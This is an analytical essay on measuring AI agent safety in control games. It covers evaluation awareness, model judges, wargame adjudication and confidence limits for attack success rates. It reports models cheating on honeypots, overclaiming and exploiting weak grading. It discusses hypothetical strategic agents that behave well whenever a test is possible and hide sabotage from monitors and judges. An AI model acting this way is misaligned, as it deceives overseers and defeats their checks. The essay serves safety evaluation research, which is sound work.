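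In November 2026, OpenAI published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which directly compares model behaviour in evaluations and in real use. It covers long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide what to do. Hsu and Arnesen matched each evaluation with decisions from real use that tested a comparable distinction, and defined the gap as the difference between a model's performance in the two.

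All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations, some substantially. The obvious fear is the reverse, that models do better in evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

To see whether those ideas mattered, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

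An agent that guesses wrongly what a game is testing may act differently in the game than it would in real work. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and finds a notice that a folder is off limits. If it decides that the exercise is a test of persistence, it may ignore the notice. An agent doing the same job for a real customer has no test to pass, so it may just ask for permission.

The comparison is reliable only if the staged cases closely match the real ones. If the staged warnings were vaguer than real ones, or the staged shortcuts more tempting, agents would do worse in the evaluations even if they suspected nothing. The experiment avoids this problem because it changed what the models were told about the evaluation's purpose. It shows that a model's idea of the objective can change its behaviour, but not how much of the original gap this explains. Hsu and Arnesen say only that awareness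 of the objective may explain the gap.

In a control game, the red team's agent already has the objective of attacking, but the wording around that objective could still affect how it behaves. An agent told "this exercise tests our monitor" may concentrate on evading the monitor, while one told only about the approval rule may concentrate on removing the rule. A firm could run both versions and see whether the success rate changes.

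The agent's behaviour on the honest jobs is more likely to differ from its behaviour outside the game. The payroll firm used 1,000 of these jobs to set its monitor's threshold, and nobody told the agent what they were for. If the agent suspected a test and guessed its purpose wrongly, it might have behaved more oddly than usual. The monitor would then have given the honest jobs higher suspicion scores, the firm would have set the threshold too high, and attacks could go undetected.

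### Three measurements of evaluation awareness

The most recent figures on evaluation awareness look very inconsistent, although they all concern one model, which Anthropic released in November 2026 as Claude Mythos 5.2 and, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour or believing that it is being tested.

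In Anthropic's automated audits of model behaviour, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts were judged to show that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, then a judge scores it from 1 to 10, and these percentages count scores of 6 or more. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because awareness could make a choice more careful or less careful.

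peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect on behaviour. The experiment used a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting way to cheat. At the top of the prompt, peralice added one line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with cheating at 57% before and 53% after.

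| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Cases in which the model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Anthropic | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of test awareness connect to a choice | 43% |
| peralice | Change in cheating when the prompt mentions a benchmark | From 34% to 7% |

These figures can't be ranked or averaged, because they come from different tasks and have different thresholds. The last one also measures a response to being told, whereas the other two measure suspicions the model formed by itself. Because the figures cover different cases, it would be wrong to infer that awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43 of every 96 cases where it had a suspicion.

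A high rate of awareness doesn't even mean that a test is misleading. In this invented example, two models take the same test.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which it suspects a test | 96% | 43% |
| Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | 5% | 0% |
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't | 5% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour the tester sees | 5% | 5.7% |
| Misbehaviour in real use, if it suspects nothing there | 5% | 10% |

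Model X nearly always suspects a test, yet its test result matches its real behaviour exactly. Model Y suspects a test less than half the time, yet its test result shows only a little over half of its real misbehaviour. To interpret a result, the tester needs the difference between the second and third rows, which can't be worked out from how often a model suspects a test.

peralice's experiment gets closest to that difference, though for one environment only. Measurements were expensive, so peralice picked the change to the prompt that had looked most telling in earlier work, and describes the findings as very tentative. The added line also does two jobs at once. It says there is a test and it says what the test measures, so the result doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who found that the objective mattered and the bare announcement didn't.

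Another of peralice's checks suggests that honeypots can mislead testers about how honest a model is. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The improvement may be confined to situations that look like traps.

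The contrast with Fable 5.1 also shows how quickly a stand-in can go out of date. Mentioning a benchmark barely affects Fable 5.1, but a tester who assumed the same of its successor, Fable 5.2, would have been wrong. peralice wrote about models failing to react to obvious tests only four days before Fable 5.2 reacted to one.

### Testing an agent that may be strategic

Some researchers conclude that testers should assume the agent chooses its behaviour with tests in mind, rather than hope it won't notice them. They reason that a hostile agent that misbehaves in a test will probably lose its chance to act later. Because developers test models constantly, the agent can seldom be sure that a given job is real, so its safest policy is to behave well whenever a test is possible.

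*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses an agent that follows this policy fully. It behaves as though it were in an evaluation even when it sees no sign of one, and acts on its own aims only when it knows the situation is real. Making tests more realistic does little against such an agent, because this ordinarily only removes clues that they are tests. Testers would have to give the agent convincing evidence that the situation is real.

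How much a clean test record shows depends on how sure an agent must be that its work is real before it misbehaves. Suppose an agent recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work. Its chance of getting through 100 tests without a slip is about 0.6%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the firm doesn't have this kind of agent. An agent that waits until it is certain the work is real would pass all 100 nearly every time. A harmless agent would too, so the firm couldn't use the tests to tell them apart.

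Control games are a better guide to behaviour outside the test than most tests are. The red team orders the agent to attack and measures how well the defence works, so the result doesn't depend on catching the agent revealing bad intentions. This holds only if the agent isn't deliberately underperforming.

One objection is that current models don't behave like this. A model hiding its faults would do better in tests than in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite in all six of their models. This is good evidence against assuming that every agent already hides its faults in tests. It is weaker evidence about the next model, because two successive versions of Fable responded so differently to a single line. There are also signs of the reasoning a strategic agent would need. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites a report by the evaluator Apollo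 that GLM-5.3 spontaneously reasoned about how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training.

Good behaviour can still count as evidence under this assumption, despite the objection that a clean record could always be a trick. The objection would hold if testers assumed a perfectly patient agent and had only behavioural tests. But a strategic agent can still make mistakes, and the firm can also look at evidence from real use. OpenAI recommends using real conversations alongside hand-written prompts, partly because models can recognise such prompts as tests. This is less helpful for AI control, because ordinary conversations contain few chances to do serious harm, and an agent waiting for one would look fine.

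Some evidence also suggests that good behaviour in tests carries over outside them. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That wouldn't happen if models had only learned to behave well when tested. However, the tests covered only failures the company had noticed, and a strategic agent would have avoided being noticed.

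Cam suggests keeping details of particular tests and oversight methods out of models' training text, which would make it harder for models to plan around them. He says the case for this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and he wants more experiments before formally recommending it.

Brazilek and Ornament would instead make real work look more like a test, so that a hostile agent could never be sure an opportunity to attack was real. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a drawback. Their models handled warnings and restrictions worse in evaluations, apparently because they misjudged what the evaluation was for. If every payroll job looked like a test, an agent with no hostile intent might start guessing at the purpose of ordinary work and make mistakes it doesn't make now.

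## Adjudication: who decides whether an attack succeeded

In the payroll game, a program and a human referee both judged whether attacks had succeeded. The program missed six successes that the referee later added, because the program's author hadn't foreseen that the payroll system might break. The referee could judge that case by applying the game's definition of success, but two referees might disagree about a less clear one.

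### Written rules or an umpire

Wargamers have faced this choice since the nineteenth century. Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that a Prussian officer invented in 1812 and his son developed further, settled combat with tables and dice. *Virtual paradox* (Brynen, 2020) describes two early approaches: rigid adjudication, in which written rules, tables and charts determine what happens, and free adjudication, in which a knowledgeable umpire decides. According to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), the Prussians tried to write rigid rules for the outcomes of engagements, but methods that relied more on the game director's judgement gained ground as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

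Rigid rules give similar cases the same result and can be based on research into how weapons perform, but they cover only what the designer thought of. An umpire can rule on anything, but may be biased. In one game that Brynen describes, Red defeated robotic armed vehicles by sending children with blankets and spray paint to blind their sensors. A computer game would be unlikely to offer that move, but the Red player only had to describe it to the umpire, who ruled on it.

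The sponsor of a control game most needs to hear about unforeseen attacks, but a program that runs a fixed check can miss them. For example, an agent might leave the payroll software's approval rule in place but add an exception for one supplier. If the program sends its test payment to a different supplier, the software blocks it and the program records a failed attack.

Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the Naval War College's wargames, told a forum in 2022 that expert umpires also follow rules, but internal ones built from personal experience, which varies widely between experts (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). Most of that experience comes from peacetime, and Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea. Umpires are also short of time. Players in one large game submitted an average of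 683 orders per move, and adjudicators have about two hours per move in a game with two moves a day.

### Why a free game cannot show who would win

Rubel writes that in a rigidly assessed game, the players' decisions go into a known system and nobody can steer the outcome. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can work back from the outcome to its causes. In a freely assessed game, the controllers have to meet a timetable and a sponsor's objectives. They may need a particular situation to arise by Wednesday, so they work out which battle results would lead there from the forces' current positions. The final score then partly reflects what the controllers needed.

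Rubel thinks such a game can still expose defects in a plan. If an umpire sinks a tanker because the sponsor wants to study supply, and the fleet runs out of fuel two days later, the game has shown that the plan had no fuel reserve, though not how often tankers sink. In a control game, a referee might likewise rule that the monitor is offline overnight. If the night reviewer then has no way to stop a job, the firm has found a real flaw, though it still doesn't know how often attacks succeed.

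An adjudicator's ruling can produce the most striking event in a game. At the 2022 forum, the political scientist Reid Pauly described Cold War games in which American policymakers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one exception, the controllers carried out a pre-emptive strike that a team playing the Soviet Union had submitted as a contingency but never got the chance to order. A member of the audience suggested that the controllers should have asked the team first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. A control game raises the same problem when an agent writes a script that would delete the backups but never runs it. Designers should settle in the rules, before play starts, whether that counts as an attack.

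### Adjudicators as the dominant players

Downes-Martin goes further than Rubel, arguing that adjudicators have more influence than anyone else in games about unfamiliar problems. Downes-Martin starts with ordinary battles, where adjudicators know what could happen from physics and long experience of small-unit combat. They then either roll dice to pick an outcome or choose the one that best serves the sponsor's objectives.

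There are no such rules for something like an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because there have been few or no cases to learn from. The adjudicators therefore have to decide which outcomes are possible before they can decide which one occurred. They also decide what to tell each team, and the teams base their next moves on that. To steer the players towards a situation that interests the sponsor, the adjudicators must guess how the players will react, even though the game was held partly to find that out.

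The adjudicators do all this knowing no more than the players. Downes-Martin asks why their expert advisers, if they do know more, aren't playing. He concludes that the adjudicators are making up the rules of the world as they go along, and are the dominant players in a game everyone believes they are only refereeing. He calls the results "seductively compelling but ultimately unreliable".

The Global War Game of 2000, which Rubel criticised for its unrealistic national leaders, fits this description well. The controllers played those leaders. Watman, who chaired the department that ran the game, gives the department's account in *Global 2000* (2001). The designers deliberately removed nearly all political constraints, as a "laboratory condition" for studying networked warfare, and the controllers let Blue act much more aggressively than it could have in reality. Most importantly, Blue's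 leaders approved a large attack on Red's forces before Red had invaded anyone. The attack caught those forces while they were still massed, and Red never recovered.

Blue's sensors and speed made that attack possible, but Blue also needed the controllers' permission, which they gave. Rubel attributes the leaders' haste to pressure from the game's directors, while Watman describes their permissiveness as part of the design. Either way, the war might have gone differently with a more cautious group in the same roles. Watman warned against drawing broad conclusions from one game.

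Other findings from the same game didn't depend on an umpire's ruling. The players shared a real computer network, and within an hour they were regularly using all its capacity. Anyone could edit a message and post it again, so players soon couldn't tell which version of an order was authoritative. Watman acknowledges that the players were new to the system and that it may have been badly designed.

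Downes-Martin proposes treating adjudicators as players and analysing their moves too. An analyst would record what they ruled, why, what they told each team and how they expected the teams to respond. His example, a 2009 nuclear wargame, didn't include this step, so it provides no evidence that the step works, though he says it would be easy to add.

A record of the rulings can show which results depended on them, though it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. The testers can then change a ruling and see what happens. In Global 2000, they could have replayed the opening with leaders who refused to strike first. A control team can do this with little extra work by giving the same records to a second adjudicator, who rules without seeing the first one's verdicts. If one adjudicator counts nine successes and the other counts 17, the sponsor should see both numbers and the records on which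 they disagreed.

The argument applies less to control games than to games about nuclear crises, because computers mostly follow known rules. When a red team's agent deletes a file, nobody has to invent the consequence. The payroll game's adjudicators also couldn't influence play, since they ruled only after each attempt was over. They would have more influence in a game with several rounds, because the red team would drop any approach they ruled a failure. When a language model makes up the computer system's responses, as in the simulations by Olmo and colleagues, that model adjudicates every command the agent gives. Olmo and colleagues checked this adjudicator by comparing their simulations with real runs, which could never be done for Downes-Martin's crisis games.

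### Proxies for catastrophe

The questions an adjudicator has to answer in the payroll game range from plain facts to guesses about events that the game doesn't contain.

| Question | How the game can answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Did a large payment go through with one approval? | A program tries to send one |
| Did employee records leave the machine? | A program checks the network log |
| Did the agent weaken the approval rule in some way nobody had thought to test? | A person or a model reads the code |
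| Would the human reviewer have noticed? | Someone estimates it, unless real reviewers take part |
| Would the weakness have led to a ruinous loss? | Someone estimates it |

It is hard to estimate what a reviewer would notice. At the 2022 forum, Craig Koerner of the Naval War College said that a missile strike is relatively easy to evaluate, but that it is "incredibly hard to model" what happens when a headquarters is so busy that a vulnerable unit slips through unseen. An overworked reviewer with a long queue of alarms presents the same difficulty, but a control team, unlike Koerner, can test real reviewers on a realistic queue.

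No firm can stage a catastrophe, so the game counts a proxy for the harm, which in the payroll game is the missing approval rule. The missing rule would ruin the firm only if somebody also found and used the gap, the bank let the payments through, and the firm kept failing to notice. If experts put the chance of all that at between 1% and 20%, an attack success rate of 4.5% means a ruinous loss in between 0.045% and 0.9% of attempts. That is a 20-fold range, and more runs of the game won't narrow it. The firm's claim would be much better supported if it reported 4.5% as the rate at which the agent got a missing rule past the defence.

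Proxies can also mislead a firm that is comparing monitors. If one monitor misses ten attacks that would each cost a few pounds, and another misses two that could each bankrupt the firm, the second has the lower attack success rate.

Research on jailbreaking uses proxies too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled thousands of model outputs. They were told to judge whether the model had complied with a harmful request, even if its answer would fail in practice. The paper cites earlier work in which a large share of supposed jailbreaks turned out to be invented or useless. An automated judge that agreed perfectly with these labels would therefore measure compliance, which is only part of what makes an output dangerous.

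### How well model judges agree with experts

A referee can read 200 records in a few days, but not 20,000. Testers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that reads a record together with written criteria and returns a verdict. It combines the two traditions, since it gets the same written rules every time but has to interpret them as an umpire would. Unlike the monitor, which is part of the defence, the judge works after the fact and can use information the monitor doesn't have, such as the red team's instruction.

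On professional tasks with detailed scoring criteria, model judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two experts was 0.59. Two of the three model judges scored about 0.60 with the experts, and the third, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.54. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that earlier studies, many of them in education, also found good agreement when the criteria were explicit, but that researchers haven't sufficiently examined the judges' reliability elsewhere.

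A model judge can agree closely with human graders on average and still be a poor substitute for them on work written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the model judge's scores were on average only 0.01 points from the mean of the human reviewers, who typically differed among themselves by about 24 points. On a stricter test of whether the judge could replace a human grader, measured against one expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by models. Judges in control games read only model-written work, so good results on human-written work are not enough to show that a judge can decide whether an attack succeeded.

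Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models mark 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On the ten answers with complete marking rules, everyone gave similar marks. On the other five, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's reading. Polling the models would have shown near-consensus on a question that divided the experts. Model judges could similarly reject a successful attack if only one expert in three understands why the red team's code change is dangerous.

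### Do judges favour their own?

Many language models favour their own work when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Neither the quality of the answers nor the order in which the judge saw them explained the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges work from detailed criteria and is stronger for outputs the judge recognises as its own.

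Some apparent favouritism is ordinary incompetence. A model that can't answer a question may also fail to recognise that its answer is wrong, and would make the same mistake about another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier work remained statistically significant. However, those examples accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, so most of the effect remains.

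None of these experiments involved sabotage. If the bias carries over to sabotage, a judge built on the same model as the agent might read the agent's changes too generously and count too few successful attacks. A judge that merely shares the agent's weaknesses would also count too few, so the distinction hardly matters to the firm. Using a judge from another developer should help with both problems, though models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, as the Thai bar exam showed.

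### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the rate it reports. They need two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it counts as failures. In these terms, the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the measured success rate becomes:

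*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% reports a success rate of 4%, the corrected rate is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. In 1,000 attempts there would be about 26 real successes. The judge would correctly flag about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the 974 failures, so about half of the 40 successes it reports would be false.

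If the specificity is 96% instead, the estimate falls to zero, because the judge would report a 4% success rate even if every attack had failed. False successes alone could then explain the result, but that doesn't show that the defence is perfect. With a specificity of 95%, the formula gives a negative number, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) would replace with zero.

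| Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 80% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 80% | 98% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 80% | 96% | 0% |
| 4% | 20% | 98% | 11.1% |
| 26.1% | 82.5% | 94.2% | 26.5% |

The last row comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which used an automated classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The correction barely changed the result because the missed flaws and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. When successes are rare, most errors are false successes, because there are many more failures to misjudge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same for rare violations on online platforms. Control games usually have low success rates, so their results depend heavily on specificity.

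Testers estimate both numbers from a calibration set of records that people have also judged. In a set with 100 known failures, the difference between a specificity of 98% and one of 96% is two rulings. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and measured a specificity of 96.8%, from 91 correct rulings out of 94. That result is consistent with a true specificity from about 91% to 99%. For the judge that reported a 4% success rate, with a sensitivity of 80%, that range would allow a corrected rate from zero to 3.8%. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the human labels between failures and successes, which in this example would mean roughly seven or eight known failures for every known success.

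*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the reported rate by the share of attacks the judge counted as successes that people confirm. For the judge in the 2.6% example, this gives about 2.1%, because it removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real ones the judge missed.

Results from a weak judge are hard to correct. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for a judge that guesses, and dividing by a number close to zero turns small errors into large ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this number can also differ greatly for the same judge depending on which model's answers it marks. On biology questions, the number for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using a single correction for both models can make the worse one look better,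 with apparently high confidence. This is another reason to check the judge separately for each defence.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the problems and reported none in one set of conversations. The paper argues that a rate of zero from such a judge can't put any limit on the true rate without separate human data. This is right if the judge's sensitivity is unknown. But if people had measured it at 20% on the same kind of case, zero reported successes in 200 attempts would rule out true rates above about 7%.

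### When the attacker aims at the judge

The correction assumes that the judge is as likely to recognise a real success in the game as on the calibration set, and as likely to recognise a real failure, but an attacker can change both probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that the share of successes can differ between the game and the calibration set without biasing the result.

An agent that hides its sabotage well produces successes that are harder to recognise than those in the calibration set. If the judge's sensitivity is 80% on ordinary cases and 20% on these, an observed success rate of 4% means a true rate of about 11%, but the firm will calculate 2.6%. A red team that wants a high score instead benefits from failed attacks that look successful, which lower the judge's specificity. This can happen even if the red team doesn't intend it. If a judge wrongly counts one in 1,000 harmless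 outputs as a success and the red team submits 2,000 harmless variations, the chance of at least one false success is about 86%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this in practice when it tested four automated judges on five attacks against older, openly available models, using 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, although earlier studies had reported high agreement with people. The judges' mistakes inflated the success rates of many attacks, including one that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already called harmful, which excluded obvious refusals and made the cases harder than average. The coin-flip figure therefore doesn't apply to all the outputs a judge has to classify. But a reported success rate counts only the outputs that a judge has called successes, and those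 verdicts were often wrong.

In a control game, the judge may also miss the same kinds of attack as the monitor. In the payroll game, the agent actually removed the approval rule 150 times, and the monitor missed nine of those. If a model judge replaced the referee and recognised 130 of the 141 attacks the monitor caught, but only two of the nine it missed, the firm would report two successes in 200 attempts, or 1%. The judge's sensitivity over all 150 is 88%, so even if it never counts a false success, correcting for sensitivity raises the estimate only to 1.1%. The true rate is 4.5%. The correction falls short because it uses the judge's average sensitivity, which is much higher than its sensitivity to the attacks the monitor missed.

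A firm can avoid much of this by building its calibration set from the red team's own records. The set should include attacks the monitor missed as well as those it caught, and attempts the judge called failures as well as those it called successes. If the red team doesn't see the judge's verdicts until the search is over, it won't be tempted to tailor its attacks to the judge. Where a program can determine whether an attack succeeded, the firm doesn't need the judge's opinion and can use those cases to test the judge.

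Human labels can also be wrong. If the sabotage is subtle enough to fool the referee, the calibration set records it as a failed attack, and a judge that misses it is scored as correct. The red team can help because it knows what it was trying to do. After play ends, it can point to the line of code that it thinks does the damage, and the referee can run that code to check.

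## From game results to rates: repetition, sampling and comparison

Even when a referee rules correctly on every attack, luck can still decide the result. In the instructional game that a Blue player dismissed as a "dice game", Red scored a hit only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. The chance of hitting on five particular rolls in a row is 0.2⁵, which Rubel gives as roughly three in ten thousand. But in a game with 100 such rolls, the chance of a five-hit streak somewhere is about 2.4%, so a college that plays 40 of these games should expect to see one about once.

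Many repetitions would show such a streak to be an outlier. Rubel also considers replacing dice with a table that always gives the same battle result for the same ratio of forces. Luck can't distort that game, but its results then depend entirely on the table being right. A control team could do something similar by fixing the random choices in its agent's output, so that every run gives the same result. But a real agent varies from run to run, so the team would not learn how often the attacker succeeds, which the firm wants to know.

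### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Some wargamers do repeat their games. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe their 24 runs of a CSIS game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, all under the same written rules. They played the scenario they thought most likely three times, then changed assumptions to see what difference each made. In most scenarios Taiwan stayed autonomous, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

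In one run, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Cancian and colleagues say that anyone who had seen only that game would have drawn a badly mistaken conclusion, since other Chinese strategies did much better. The problem was the strategy rather than bad dice, so replaying it a hundred times might have produced a similar disaster each time. Repetition was more useful when it brought in new players with different ideas. Most new ideas were worse than the old ones, but some were improvements. Players also pointed out uncertainties that the designers had missed.

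The project ended up with 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 33.5 million possible scenarios, and 24 runs would cover fewer than one in a million. Cancian and colleagues therefore concentrated on assumptions that were both uncertain and likely to matter, such as whether a particular American missile can hit moving ships.

This is a sensible way to explore a problem, but it doesn't produce a probability of winning. The share of wins behind "most scenarios" depends on which scenarios the designers chose, and adding ten pessimistic ones would lower it without any change in Taiwan's defences. Three runs of one scenario are also very few, since even three wins would be consistent with losing as much as 63% of the time. Cancian and colleagues say people can reasonably use the range of results to judge how such a war might go, but they don't claim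 to predict the future with certainty or to have identified causes as an experiment would.

### What repetition leaves in place

Repeating a game doesn't correct errors in its rules. In the Taiwan game, one table determines how many missiles from a salvo of 25 hit a group of ships. Cancian and colleagues estimate that 15% of the missiles fail at launch or malfunction, interceptors stop 91% of the rest, electronic warfare and close-in defences are 70% effective against those that remain, and 10% of the missiles still left miss. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.5 hits per salvo. The printed table gives an average of just over one, not counting the one roll in 20 that destroys the whole group.

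The designers also allowed for a catastrophic error by either side, but this doesn't explain the additional ordinary hits. The table is close to what the calculation would give if the last defences let 70% of missiles through instead of stopping 70%. There may be an unstated reason for this. If it is a mistake, the table overstated hits on surface ships in every game that used it, and playing more games would only have made the losses look more certain.

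League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare a bias that affects every run of a game to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight. They make this comparison about AI players because every copy of a model has the same biases, whereas a new group of people at least brings different ones.

League and Dawson's own small experiment shows how much the setup can matter. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and the players found ways to avoid war. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons didn't change that. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. His players had goals set for them and chose from a menu of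 moves, while League and Dawson had at first let theirs set their own goals and write their own moves. Either difference might explain the results, and a few runs of each case are too few to tell which.

They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, split into four groups that differ only in whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu. Most games they have reviewed that were presented as analytic lack adequate statistics and enough control baselines (comparison runs without the feature under study). A control team can run such baselines more easily than most wargamers can. Without a second wording of the red team's instruction, for instance, the team could not tell whether the words "side task" affect the results, even after 10,000 runs of the payroll game.

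### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the payroll firm improves its monitor, the red team makes 300 new attempts, and none gets through. The true success rate needn't be zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or 4.9%. The firm can therefore put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any number of independent attempts *n* without a success, the upper limit *p* solves

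*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

and for large *n* it is close to 3 divided by *n*. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that also depends on what the firm had reason to believe beforehand.

The payroll game's original figure of 4.5% was also uncertain. Nine successes in 200 independent attempts give a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1% to 8.4%.

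Kaur applies this reasoning to eight public test suites for AI models, using each suite's size and a range of assumed harm rates to calculate how often the suite would detect no harm from a model that sometimes causes it.

| True rate of harm | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 10,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
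| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that suites of this size can provide useful evidence about harms that occur about once in 100 trials, but very little about harms a hundred times rarer. To keep the chance of seeing no harm below 5%, a test needs 299 trials if the true rate is 1 in 100, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000.

A firm may want stronger evidence if mistakes would be serious. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 clean trials. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator needs 92,097. Running that many long agent jobs would be hard in many control games, so the firm would need other evidence, such as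 a design that makes the harm impossible.

The mathematics isn't new, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumptions. The eight suites measure different things. One mostly tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice exam. The calculations therefore show what a suite of a given size could establish, not how good each suite is. They also assume that the test cases resemble real use. When Kaur compared the prompts in two of the suites with about 9,000 real user queries, the suites' prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

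### Ten strategies, thirty runs each

The 1% limit requires 300 independent attempts, but a red team is more likely to think of a few attacks and run each one many times. The 300 attempts might be ten strategies run 30 times each. Runs of the same strategy tend to end the same way, and the strength of this tendency can be measured as a correlation. The correlation is 0 if two runs of one strategy are no more alike than runs of two different strategies, and 1 if each strategy either always works or never does.

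A standard formula, which Kaur recommends reporting, converts correlated runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number per strategy, and *ρ* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as 300 / 15.5, or about 19, independent runs. Putting 19 into the earlier equation raises the upper limit from 1% to roughly 15%.

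That 15% is an approximation, and it is too high in this case. The formula describes how much an average varies, which isn't quite the same as how likely a string of zeros is. Kaur warns against using it this way and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each strategy has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution of possible rates. For these 300 runs, that model gives an upper limit of about 7%.

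| Correlation within a strategy | Effective runs | Upper limit, quick approximation | Upper limit, beta-binomial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

The firm can't estimate the correlation from a record with no successful attacks, because 300 failed attacks look the same whether or not the strategies differ. It has to use earlier games in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a high correlation to be safe.

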